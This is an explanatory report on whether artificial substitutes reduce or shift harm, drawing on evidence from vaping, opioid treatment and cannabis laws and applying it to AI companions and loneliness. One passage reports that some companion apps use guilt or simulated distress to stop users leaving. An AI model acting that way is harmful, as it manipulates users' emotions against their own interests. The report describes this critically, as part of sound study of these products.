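# Do artificial substitutes reduce or displace harm, and what this means for AI companions

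## What does it mean for a substitute to reduce, move or increase a harm?

AI companions are chatbots designed or used mainly for company, friendship or romance. Their supporters claim that they will relieve loneliness and reduce sexual exploitation, which means using another person sexually through coercion, deception, abuse of vulnerability or abuse of a child. Both claims assume that if a machine meets a want that would otherwise go unmet or lead to harm, the loneliness or abuse will decline. Critics reply that the machine may keep people apart or strengthen the desire it was meant to satisfy.

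People have argued this way about other products for decades. Health researchers have studied whether e-cigarettes draw smokers away from cigarettes, and whether methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe for heroin dependence, keeps people off heroin. Defenders of pornography, legal sex work and sex dolls call them safer outlets, while opponents think they spread the harm. Several of these older cases offer evidence that AI companions still lack, such as long records and legal changes that allow before-and-after comparisons.

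The comparison is weaker for loneliness than for exploitation. Smoking, injecting heroin and abusing a child are acts, and fewer of them means less harm. Loneliness is a need. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes it as the pain of having less social connection than one wants, and estimates that it affects one person in six worldwide. Lonely people would otherwise look for company, which nobody wants to reduce. An e-cigarette that replaces every cigarette is a success, but most people would see a chatbot that replaces every conversation with a friend as a failure, even if the user felt fine. Exploitation fits the older cases better, but it differs greatly in who is harmed. A smoker who misjudges the safety of vaping bears most of the harm, whereas a failed outlet for sexual abuse harms a victim who never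 chose to take the risk.

### Substitutes, complements and dual use

A substitute is a product or activity that people take up in place of another, while a complement is one they take up alongside the other and which raises its use. Economists tell them apart by looking at how people respond to prices. If people buy more e-cigarettes when cigarette prices rise, the cross-price effect is positive and the two are substitutes. If they buy fewer, the effect is negative and the two are complements. The result can differ even for the same pair of goods. *A missing link*, a study of sugary drinks and cigarettes in China, reviews earlier work on smoking and drinking in which some researchers estimated a negative effect and others a positive one, perhaps because countries and groups of buyers differ. For cigarettes and e-cigarettes, a growing body of research points to substitution, according to *Illegal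 markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*. Friendship has no price, so researchers can't apply this test to it directly and have to compare hours or numbers of contacts instead. Malfacini (2025), as summarised in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), treats the distinction between substitutes and complements as a key determinant of whether AI companions help people flourish.

Many people take up the new product and keep the old habit, a pattern called dual use. *Vaping cessation interventions* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 107 studies in which people who both smoked and vaped had higher risks of asthma, chronic lung disease and stroke than people who only smoked. This is an association, and smokers who already feel ill may be more likely to start vaping. Even so, it would be a mistake to count every vaper as a smoker whose risk has fallen.

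Harm can also be displaced, which means that it shifts to another place, person or form without shrinking. Car safety is a partial example, because some of the harm shifted but the total fell. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in the US Institute of Medicine's 2001 book on tobacco, cites the economists Chirinko and Harper, who found that air bags cut road deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. They also found that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose, which fits the idea that drivers who feel safer take more risks.

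Displacement of contact, by contrast, occurs when the time or attention a person gives to a technology comes out of time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by following users of the chatbot platform Character.AI for about a year. Amplification occurs when a substitute increases the behaviour its defenders hoped it would replace, which is the outcome they most want to rule out.

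One way a substitute could increase harm is by acting as a gateway, meaning that using it causes people to take up the more harmful behaviour. The rival explanation, common liability, is that the same traits and circumstances lead people to both, so a teenager who vapes and later smokes might have smoked anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations requires methods that separate the substitute's effect from the influence of those shared traits and circumstances.

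### Counting the net effect

The net effect is the change in total harm after counting people who switch, people who use both and newcomers. *Principles of Harm Reduction* starts from an equation by the drug-policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter:

total harm = harmfulness per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

A safer product lowers the first factor, but it can also change the others. If people think a habit has become less dangerous, more of them may start it, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may return. Those who carry on may also do more of it, as smokers did when low-tar cigarettes arrived. The chapter treats these effects as possible and says only data can show how large they are. In some fields they turn out to be small. Four studies of American schools that gave out condoms found little sign that more pupils had sex as a result.

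Shahab (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Vaping*, lists the groups that a count for e-cigarettes needs. Some smokers switch for good, some quit nicotine altogether, and some do both. Among non-smokers, some vape and stop there, some go on to cigarettes, and some who would have smoked never do because they vape. The last group is easy to forget, because it consists of cigarettes that nobody lit. A simple formula puts most of this together:

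change in harm = −s(h − l) + d·l + n·l + g·h

Here h is the harm per person from the old behaviour and l is the harm per person from the substitute. The number of people who switch to the substitute or never start the old behaviour is s, and each of them avoids h − l of harm. Dual users, d, keep the old harm and each add l. Newcomers who stay with the substitute, n, add l each, and newcomers who move on to the old behaviour, g, add h each.

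Suppose 1,000 people would engage in the old behaviour without the substitute, at 10 units of harm each, for a total of 10,000 units. The substitute does one unit of harm per user.

| Group | People | Change per person | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch or never start (s) | 300 | −9 | −2,700 |
| Dual users (d) | 100 | +1 | +100 |
| Newcomers who stay with the substitute (n) | 400 | +1 | +400 |
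| Newcomers who move on to the old behaviour (g) | 100 | +10 | +1,000 |
| Net effect | | | −1,200 |

Total harm falls by 1,200, to 8,800. If 250 newcomers rather than 100 take up the old behaviour, and nothing else changes, the harm they add rises to 2,500 and total harm ends up 300 above the original 10,000. The break-even point is 220, a little over a third of all newcomers.

The example suggests that disputes are likely to centre on how much safer the substitute is. When it is much safer, newcomers who stay with it add little harm. With g at 100, their number could grow from 400 to 1,600 before the gain disappeared. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society*, a Norwegian study of the moist tobacco that users hold under the lip, cites a similar model. For each smoker who switched to snus, between 14 and 25 ex-smokers would have to take it up to cancel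 the gain. If the substitute is only moderately safer, total harm can rise. In the example, it rises by 2,000 with l at 5 and g at 100.

The formula is crude in ways that matter later. It assumes that dual users do not cut down, although some do, and that the two harms add up. It gives every unit of harm the same weight, whereas *Principles of Harm Reduction* notes that societies usually care more about harm to children. It also has no separate term for people who never use the substitute but change their behaviour because of it. Shahab's example is vaping making smoking look normal again, or outdated. These people belong in g or s, but a survey of users will miss them.

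To apply these terms to loneliness, let h be the harm of being lonely and l whatever harm remains or arises with the companion. Then s is the number of people a chatbot makes less lonely, and d is the number who use it and stay as lonely as before. Newcomers are people who were not lonely to begin with. Of these, n come to little harm and g become lonely because the chatbot took the place of friends. Much of the argument about AI companions is about the size of g.

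### How a substitute might work, or backfire

A substitute could reduce harm in three ways. It may satisfy the same need, as a vape does by supplying the nicotine a smoker would get from a cigarette. It may take up time that people might otherwise spend doing something more harmful. Or it may work by catharsis, in which releasing an urge through a harmless act weakens the urge.

Three other mechanisms could increase harm. In habituation, people grow used to a stimulus and want a stronger one for the same effect. Norms may also change, as people who see an imitation of a behaviour tolerated come to find the behaviour itself more acceptable. People may also lose skills they no longer practise, such as making conversation with someone who can be bored or offended.

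Some of these can work in either direction. A chatbot might wear down social skills or offer a place to practise them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI companions to practise social interaction. It also proposes a mechanism with no close parallel in tobacco or drugs. When users try to leave, some companion apps use guilt or simulated distress to keep them there, and people may then give the software the care they would otherwise give to a person. General-purpose assistants may displace contact in a more ordinary way. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant could answer a question its user would have asked a colleague, though it could also free time for friends.

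### What loneliness is and how researchers measure it

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want. It differs from social isolation, which is an objective lack of contact, so people may be content with few friends or lonely with many. *The Missing Measure of Loneliness* compares momentary loneliness to hunger or thirst, a signal that prompts a person to repair something, and describes chronic loneliness as a self-reinforcing loop of thoughts and behaviour with links to serious illness. If the comparison with hunger is right, a product that eases momentary loneliness might do good by breaking the loop, or harm by removing the prompt to see people. Either effect could accompany a lower loneliness score an hour after a chat, so that score alone can't show which one occurred.

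Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 statements that people rate from "never" to "often". *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 2,300 reports that used one of the eight leading questionnaires, and 64% of them used this one. The paper classes seven of the scale's items as measuring emotional loneliness, the lack of anyone close, and eleven as measuring social loneliness, the lack of a circle to belong to. The other two, including "I am an outgoing person", did not measure loneliness, and all eight questionnaires had such items.

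Large surveys often use a three-item version that covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Each item is scored from one to three, so totals run from 3 to 9. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, a study protocol, notes that researchers disagree about the score at which a person counts as lonely. It also describes the main alternative, the De Jong Gierveld scale, whose short form has six items on social and emotional loneliness.

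None of these scales was written with chatbots in mind, and the wording can affect a chatbot user's score. One UCLA item reads "I can find companionship when I want it". Someone who sees nobody but has an always-available chatbot might truthfully agree. Other items refer to "people", and having the chatbot might not change that person's answers to those.

### How many people use AI for company

Estimates range from 4% to a third of adults, mostly because surveys ask different questions. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily. The 4% estimate comes from *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a Pew chart from the same survey, which shows that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional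 support or advice and 4% for companionship.

Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", almost seven times Pew's figure. The group included anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. These are about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's figure. Even so, 31% of the group called their chatbot a friend.

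British figures are higher, but they come from a question that combines several uses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship. Research on dedicated apps therefore covers a small and probably unusual share of the people who use AI in these ways. Companionship is still a minor use of general-purpose assistants. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

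The dedicated apps are still large. De Freitas reports that Character.AI has 28 million active users, Replika has 2.5 million, and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, has more than 660 million users. Teenagers are the most enthusiastic users. De Freitas cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation.

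Some users of AI companions have a human partner. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. For them the chatbot is an addition to a human relationship, at least at first, and whether it goes on to replace that relationship also concerns their partners.

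## How can researchers tell whether a substitute caused a change?

To work out a substitute's net effect, researchers need to know how much harm would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe that, so they estimate it from people or places that went without the substitute. Much of the argument over vaping, pornography and AI companions is about whether those people or places make a fair comparison.

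Comparing users with non-users is the easiest approach, but it misleads because people choose what they use. Vaping may look more helpful than it is if determined quitters are more likely than other smokers to try it, or less helpful if heavily addicted smokers are. *Use of e-Cigarettes in Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Santiago-Torres, Mull and colleagues, 2023) compared 465 smokers who took up e-cigarettes with 1,097 who did not. The data came from a randomised trial, but the trial had assigned people to smartphone apps for quitting, and participants chose for themselves whether to vape. Studies of teenagers who vape and later smoke have the same problem, called common liability, because the same traits may lead to both. Lonely people may also be more likely to download an AI companion, so users could score as lonelier than non-users even if the app helped them.

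Comparing trends over time misleads because other things change too. Montefiore Einstein's *Medical Cannabis Program Reduces Opioid Use* (2025), a news release, describes 204 adults who took opioids for chronic pain and had just joined New York's medical cannabis programme. Over 18 months their average daily dose fell by 22%, from the equivalent of 73.3 mg of morphine to 57 mg. But participants who received a 30-day supply of cannabis took only 3.5 mg a day less than those who received none in the same month. Taken at face value, that difference is about a fifth of the fall. Doctors were prescribing fewer opioids anyway, and patients often try a new treatment when their pain is at its worst, so their pain tends to ease somewhat whatever they take.

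### Four research designs

In a randomised trial, researchers assign volunteers by lottery to the substitute or to something else, so that people don't choose their own group. They then compare the groups later. If the groups are large enough, they will start out alike on average in motivation, addiction and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Researchers have to count everyone in their assigned group, even people who never used the product, because dropping them would make the groups depend on people's choices again.

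The comparison group's treatment also matters. *The effect of e-cigarettes on smoking cessation and cigarette smoking initiation* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that compared e-cigarettes with placebo e-cigarettes, nicotine replacement therapy or no e-cigarettes. A smoker deciding between an e-cigarette and a nicotine patch needs the comparison with nicotine replacement therapy.

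A trial's main weakness is that it covers only its participants, and only while it lasts. Researchers can use a trial among smokers to estimate how many switch to vaping, but not how many teenagers start vaping because vapes are on sale. Some trials would also be unethical, such as giving e-cigarettes to teenagers who don't smoke, or waiting to see which participants abuse a child. To study such outcomes, researchers rely on natural experiments, which are changes in law, supply or access that the people affected did not choose.

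Difference-in-differences is the most common way to analyse a natural experiment. It compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose a state legalises a substitute, and deaths from the old behaviour rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000 people, while in similar states without the law they rise from 9 to 13.

effect = (12 − 10) − (13 − 9) = −2

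The law appears to have prevented two deaths per 100,000, even though deaths rose after it passed. With many states and years, researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression:

ln(death rate) = b × law + state effect + year effect + controls

Here "law" is 1 in years when a state has the law and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects every state at once. The percentage change in deaths is 100 × (e^b − 1).

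The method assumes parallel trends: without the law, deaths in the adopting states would have moved in step with deaths elsewhere. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the law, but not whether they would have kept matching without it. Another problem arises when states pass laws in different years, because the standard regression uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for later ones. Suppose a law prevents one death in its first year, two in its second, and so on. In 2010, deaths fall by one both in a state that passes the law that year and in a state that passed it in 2005, so comparing the two suggests that the law did nothing.

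When only one place changes and no single neighbour resembles it, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other places. They might combine 50% of one state, 30% of another and 20% of a third, choosing the weights so that the mix closely tracks the state that changed beforehand. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. To judge whether chance could explain it, researchers repeat the exercise for each place that did not change. With 20 comparison places, the strongest possible result is that the place that changed has the largest gap of the 21, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

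But the gap also includes the effects of anything else that happened in that place at the same time. Oregon decriminalised drug possession in February 2021 and reversed the law in 2024. *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* (Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa, 2026) used synthetic controls to estimate about 1,186 extra overdose deaths there from 2021 to 2023, and another 1,895 in Washington, where a court ruling had a similar legal effect. But fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, was spreading through the region in the same years.

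Adjusting for fentanyl is difficult. One measure is its share of the drugs that forensic laboratories report. Hall and colleagues argue that this share may have risen partly because police enforced drug laws less and laboratories reported fewer other drugs. They still found extra deaths when they used other measures of fentanyl. *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA* (2026) instead raises the possibility that the rise in deaths had nothing to do with decriminalization, since opioid deaths had begun to climb nationally about five years earlier.

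Evidence from a single state or country also has a statistical weakness. According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), a survey of methods, the usual formulas can badly understate uncertainty when only one or a few places changed. A result can then look more precise than it is, even if the comparison group is large.

The fourth tool is the instrumental variable, something that pushes people towards the substitute but has no other connection with the outcome. Distance to the nearest cannabis shop is a possible example. Suppose that 12% of people who live near a shop use cannabis daily, against 8% of those who live farther away, and that 5.0% of the people nearby take opioids daily, against 5.4% of the others. The estimate is the difference in opioid use divided by the difference in cannabis use:

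effect = (5.0 − 5.4) / (12 − 8) = −0.1

For every ten people who use cannabis because a shop is near, one fewer person takes opioids every day. This estimate is valid only if distance to a shop affects opioid use solely through cannabis use. If shops open in richer districts, the estimate also includes the benefits of wealth, and no test can fully rule that out. The estimate applies only to people whose cannabis use depends on distance, not to those who would use it anyway.

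### Medical cannabis and opioid deaths

The best-known warning about these methods comes from research on whether people replace opioids with cannabis, which carries a much lower risk of overdose. In *Medical cannabis laws and opioid analgesic overdose mortality in the United States* (2014), Marcus Bachhuber and colleagues studied death certificates from all 50 states for 1999 to 2010. Three states had medical cannabis laws before 1999, and ten more passed them by 2010. Using a regression with state and year effects, they found that states with these laws had 24.8% fewer opioid overdose deaths per person (95% confidence interval 9.5% to 37.5%). The gap generally widened, from 19.9% in a law's first year to 33.3% in its sixth.

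The researchers also looked at deaths from heart disease and septicaemia, which cannabis laws should not affect, and found no difference in either, according to an extract in Drug Policy Facts' *Lower Opioid Overdose Mortality Rates In States With Medical Cannabis Laws*. They still wrote that "a direct causal link cannot be established". Advocates were less cautious, and the paper helped persuade some states to approve cannabis as a treatment for opioid addiction.

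Shover, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association between medical cannabis laws and opioid overdose mortality has reversed*, applied the same method to a longer period. They found that opioid deaths were 21% lower in states with the laws from 1999 to 2010, close to the original result, but 23% higher when they extended the data to 2017. They thought both associations were probably spurious. Route Fifty's *The Misplaced Optimism in Legal Pot* (2019) explains that the 13 states that passed the laws early were mostly in the West, where the opioid epidemic had followed a different course.

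According to Recovery Research Institute's *Proceed with caution*, cannabis laws could reduce deaths only if cannabis were easier to get in states with those laws, people took it in place of opioids, and enough of them did so to affect a whole state's death rate. If so, recreational laws should have a stronger effect than medical ones, and laws limited to products low in THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, should have a weaker one. Shover and colleagues did not find that pattern.

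Another problem is that only about 2.5% of people used medical cannabis. If they had the average risk of overdose and cannabis prevented every death among them, total deaths would fall by 2.5%. For total deaths to fall by 25%, cannabis would have to prevent every death among users whose risk was ten times the average. Pain patients on opioids face a higher risk than most people, but the New York patients were still taking 57 mg of opioids a day after 18 months in a supervised programme.

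Inferring from the state figures that cannabis users were less likely to die is an example of the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. A state's death rate can fall even if its cannabis users fare no better than anyone else. For the same reason, the later figures don't show that cannabis users were more likely to die.

The result may have changed sign because of seemingly minor choices in the analysis, which mattered a great deal when Mathur and Ruhm (2022) re-ran four earlier studies in *Marijuana Legalization and Opioid Deaths*. Between 15% and 25% of overdose death records did not identify the type of drug, so the researchers estimated which of these deaths involved opioids. They also corrected the dates of the laws, added controls and gave large states more weight. These changes shrank the estimated benefit for 1999 to 2010 by more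 than 40%. Allowing each state its own long-term trend shrank it by more than 80%.

They then extended the data to 2019 and varied the first and last years of the analysis. Medical cannabis laws looked least harmful when the period ended in 2009 or 2010, so Bachhuber and colleagues had happened to use one of the most favourable periods. With the full data, Mathur and Ruhm estimated that states with medical cannabis shops had opioid death rates 15% to 32% higher than they would otherwise have had. The evidence of an increase was weaker for legalisation without shops, partly because deaths in those states had begun to rise faster before the laws passed.

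Newer methods have weakened both conclusions. *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality* (Nguyen, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) compared each state that opened cannabis shops only with states that had the same other opioid laws but had not yet opened shops. The standard regression had suggested that recreational cannabis significantly reduced opioid deaths, but with the stricter comparison the estimated reduction was smaller and no longer significant. The plausible effects ranged from 8.18 fewer deaths per 100,000 people to 2.07 more, when the average state had 10.5. This result doesn't show that the laws have no effect, because the range includes both a 78% fall in deaths and a 20% rise.

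### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Association between state cannabis laws and opioid outcomes* (Fink, Gorfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to October 2025. Medical cannabis laws were associated with fewer overdose deaths in earlier studies but not in recent ones. Studies of recreational laws had conflicting results. None of the 43 studies found that either kind of law reduced opioid use disorder (opioid addiction).

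The same researchers can reach different verdicts with different methods. In *Recreational marijuana legalization's impact and opioid death rates*, Denkyirah, March and colleagues (2025) built synthetic controls for Colorado, Washington and Oregon. They estimated 6.49, 2.89 and 4.8 fewer deaths, respectively, after recreational shops opened, but none of these estimates was statistically significant. Later that year, most of the same team used difference-in-differences in *Because I Got High?* (2025) and found about 3.51 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. That result was significant according to *Adult-Use Marijuana Legalization Associated With Fewer Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2025), a summary by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis. The two sets of estimates are similar in size and differ mainly in their statistical certainty.

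Larger studies have mostly found little or no benefit. *The role of prescription opioid and cannabis supply policies on opioid overdose* (Cerda, Wheeler-Martin and colleagues, 2025) found no independent link between legal cannabis supply and opioid deaths in US counties from 2013 to 2020. *The Impact of Medical Cannabis Laws on Cannabis and Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) compared pain patients in seven states that introduced medical cannabis with patients in 17 that did not, and found no detectable change in treatment for addiction or overdose.

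Unlike state totals, data on individuals can show which people changed. Mannes, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Use Disorder in Veterans Health Administration Patients*, analysed the records of between 3.2 and 4.4 million US veterans a year. Diagnoses of opioid use disorder rose by 0.06 percentage points after medical cannabis laws and by a further 0.07 points after recreational ones, from a base of about 1.1%. The increase was larger among patients with chronic pain, who should have gained most from switching to cannabis.

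Other studies suggest that some people do switch. *The relationship of medical and recreational cannabis laws with opioid misuse* (Martins, Bruzelius and colleagues, 2025) found no overall change in opioid misuse in a national survey. Among people who had used cannabis in the past year, the odds of opioid misuse were 43% lower in states with medical laws, but the pattern did not hold in states with recreational laws.

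Boston University's *Opioid Use Dropped in States that Legalized Recreational Cannabis* describes a 2026 study of nearly 29,000 people who inject drugs. Daily opioid use fell by 9 to 11 percentage points more in states that added recreational legalisation than in states with medical cannabis only. These people face some of the highest risks, so a benefit among them could matter even if it hardly changed statewide figures. Participants reported their own drug use, however, and daily cannabis use did not rise overall. The lead researcher, Danielle Haley, suggests that stronger and cheaper cannabis might help people cut down on opioids without using cannabis more often, but without a rise in use it is harder to be sure that cannabis was the cause.

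### When the records change

All these designs can fail if a policy changes the records as well as the behaviour. This problem, called the reporting effect, is most serious for sexual offences, which victims often do not report. Suppose 1,000 offences occur in a year and victims report 20% of them. After a change in the law, offences fall to 900, but victims feel safer going to the police and report 25%. Reported offences would rise from 200 to 225 even though fewer offences occurred.

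| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Share reported | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 225 | +12.5% |

Recorded cases rise although offences have fallen. An increase in reporting to just over 22% would hide the fall completely. Conversely, if offences rose to 1,100 and reporting fell to 15%, the police would record 165 cases, which would look like an improvement.

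A law that changes reporting in one state and not in others can mislead a difference-in-differences study, because it produces the kind of gap the method measures. Researchers can compare police records with anonymous surveys of victims, or use outcomes that are harder to miss, such as homicides. But surveys depend on memory and willingness to answer, and few sexual offences end in death. The same caution applies to studies of Sweden's law against buying sex, one of which was retracted by its journal. The rise in diagnoses among veterans could also partly reflect doctors asking more questions about opioids after cannabis became legal.

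### Publication, funding and short-term outcomes

Researchers publish only some of the studies they carry out. If 20 teams study a law that does nothing, on average one will find a significant effect at the usual 5% threshold. Publication bias occurs when that team's paper is more likely to be published than any of the other 19, and it distorts reviews of published work.

Nguyen and colleagues tested for links between two kinds of cannabis law and three types of opioid death. One of the six tests was significant, showing fewer deaths from synthetic opioids after recreational legalisation. If the laws had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the six would still be significant about a quarter of the time.

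Money and advocacy can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers reach the public. Marijuana Moment's *Marijuana Legalization Is Linked To 'Significant Reductions' In Opioid Overdoses* covers a federally funded study of 107.5 million insured adults, in which non-fatal overdoses were 15.5% lower with medical cannabis shops and 11.9% lower with recreational laws. The article also lists about ten other studies, all of which favour cannabis. It does not mention that other researchers have found no effect or an increase in deaths. Co-authors can also have ties to opposing sides. Mathur and Ruhm disclose that Ruhm had consulted for plaintiffs in opioid lawsuits and that Mathur had supported defendants, though they state that neither role was related to their study.

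Researchers also tend to measure what they can observe quickly, and prescriptions are easier to study than deaths. *Cannabis Laws and Opioid Use Among Commercially Insured Patients With Cancer Diagnoses* (Lozano-Rojas, Bethel and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer cancer patients received opioid prescriptions after cannabis shops opened. But fewer prescriptions do not necessarily mean less harm. *Medical marijuana policies, opioid prescriptions, and adverse events among patients* covers 34,911 people who had cancer surgery. Where medical cannabis shops had opened, the share of patients with prescriptions for strong opioids was 4.6 percentage points lower, but more patients had emergency visits or hospital stays.

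Policies aimed directly at prescribing can disappoint in the same way. Cerda and colleagues found 0.8 more opioid deaths per 100,000 people each year in places with laws that require doctors to check a patient's prescription history. By then, most overdoses involved opioids that no doctor had prescribed.

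## Do vaping and opioid treatment reduce harm from smoking and heroin?

Researchers have tested substitutes more thoroughly for cigarettes and heroin than for any other harmful habit in this comparison. Nicotine keeps people smoking, but smoke from burning tobacco does most of the damage, so a device that supplies nicotine without burning anything could remove much of the harm. Doctors treat heroin dependence similarly, with opioids that act for longer and come in known doses. Both substitutes act on the same brain receptors as the original drug, unlike cannabis when people use it in place of opioids.

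### Vaping as a way to stop smoking

The main evidence on adults comes from a review of e-cigarettes by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical research. The August 2026 update covers 80 randomised trials with 29,861 participants, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026). About ten in every 100 smokers given nicotine e-cigarettes stop smoking for at least six months, compared with six in 100 given nicotine patches or gum. The reviewers have high confidence in this comparison, which draws on 11 of the studies and 4,114 people.

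Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* estimates that six in 100 people quit with nicotine-free e-cigarettes and five in 100 with counselling alone or no help. Nicotine-free devices imitate the hand movements and inhaling of smoking, but about two more people in 100 quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, which suggests that the nicotine itself matters. The reviewers are less sure about the comparison with counselling or no help, because participants knew which treatment they were getting, and people given a new device may try harder to quit than those given nothing.

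The trials do not show that vaping works better than every alternative. Respiratory pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh pointed out to The Pharmaceutical Journal that the trials used varied nicotine replacement regimens. A patch combined with a faster-acting product and counselling might work as well as a vape. Angela Difeng Wu and colleagues' overview of 14 reviews found that all 21 pooled comparisons favoured nicotine e-cigarettes (HealthDay, 2026). But Wu is also an author of the Cochrane review, and the 14 reviews probably share many trials, so the overview adds little independent confirmation.

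Most people who quit smoking by vaping carry on vaping. *Longer-term use of electronic cigarettes when provided as a stop smoking aid* (Butler, Lindson and colleagues, 2022) combined nine studies and found that 70% of successful quitters still vaped after six months or more. The share was 40% with early devices that resembled cigarettes and 81% with refillable ones. In the largest trial with such data, 79 of 439 smokers who received e-cigarettes had quit after a year, and 63 of those 79 were still vaping. The speed of nicotine delivery may be one reason. Earlier research on nicotine replacement found that almost nobody still uses patches after a year, but over 5% of people stay on gum and other oral products and over 10% stay on nasal spray, which delivers nicotine faster.

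A vape may be the wrong choice for someone who wants to be free of nicotine. In a Swiss trial reported by Medical Xpress (2024), 59.6% of smokers given e-cigarettes and counselling had not smoked in the week before the six-month visit, compared with 38.5% of those given counselling without e-cigarettes. But only 20.1% of the e-cigarette group had given up nicotine altogether, compared with 33.7% of the other group.

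Dual use is a bigger complication. Butler and colleagues found that 54% of all participants who received e-cigarettes, whether or not they had quit smoking, were still vaping at six months or later. Together with Cochrane's averages, this allows a rough count for 100 smokers. Ten stop smoking, and seven of those still vape. If 54 people vape in total, the other 47 must be smoking as well. With patches or gum, 94 people would still smoke instead of 90. Let x be the harm of vaping as a share of the harm of smoking, and suppose that dual users smoke as much as before:

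change in harm = −4 + 54x

E-cigarettes do less harm overall only if vaping is less than about 7% as harmful as smoking. In 2015 Public Health England, then the national health agency, judged that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking. At that figure, the net reduction in harm is small, equal to the harm from 1.3 smokers. Critics objected that the figure relied heavily on the opinions of a small panel.

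The supposition that dual users face the full harm of smoking is probably too pessimistic. Foxon and Niaura (2026), in *Logistic regression is not enough*, cite studies in which dual users tended to smoke fewer cigarettes. If the 47 smoked a tenth less and their harm fell in proportion, the gain would rise from 1.3 to 6.0, and the advantage would disappear only if vaping were at least 16% as harmful as smoking. Harm may fall by less, because even light smokers have much of the extra risk of heart disease that smoking causes. The count also assumes that people's habits at six months are permanent, but some dual users will later quit, and others will stop vaping and go on smoking.

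Nobody has yet followed trial participants long enough to measure x directly. CEBM's *Can electronic cigarettes (EC) help people stop smoking* (2025), a briefing on the previous version of the Cochrane review, puts the longest follow-up at two years. The reviewers found no clear evidence of serious harm over that period, but most cancers caused by smoking take decades to develop.

The Mental Elf's *Is vaping really a gateway to smoking?* cites an estimate by the charity Action on Smoking and Health that 2.7 million people in Britain quit smoking with a vape in five years. Many would have quit anyway. If the trial results apply, about 40% of the 2.7 million would have failed with patches or gum, and about half would have failed with no help, so vaping may account for between 1.1 and 1.4 million of them. Misinformation could reduce the number of people who quit this way. In a 2026 survey by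 the same charity, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

### Do young people who vape go on to smoke?

Most of the dispute over newcomers concerns teenagers who vape before they have ever smoked. If vaping leads them to smoke, it may do so by making them dependent on nicotine or used to inhaling it. The rival explanation, called common liability, is that the same underlying risk factors make some teenagers more likely both to vape and to smoke.

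Researchers usually follow teenagers who have never smoked and compare those who vape with those who don't. In one study of students in California and Connecticut, 15.1% of vapers later tried cigarettes, compared with 4.4% of the others. Researchers report such results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the odds of trying cigarettes were 0.178 for vapers and 0.046 for the others, and the odds ratio is 3.9.

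Most studies put the odds of later smoking about three times higher among people who vape. *Vaping and harm in young people* (Golder, Hartwell and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews), found a link between vaping and later smoking in all 21 systematic reviews of smoking initiation, most of which gave odds near that figure. *E-cigarette Use and Subsequent Tobacco Smoking Initiation* (Kaur, Goel and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 reviews with Bayesian methods, which express the result as a range of probable values. It estimated that the odds were 3.1 times as high, with a 95% range from 2.56 to 3.72, and 2.7 times as high for adolescents. Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health also found consistent evidence of a link in its review of 81 studies, *Vaping linked to respiratory problems and smoking in children, major review finds* (2026).

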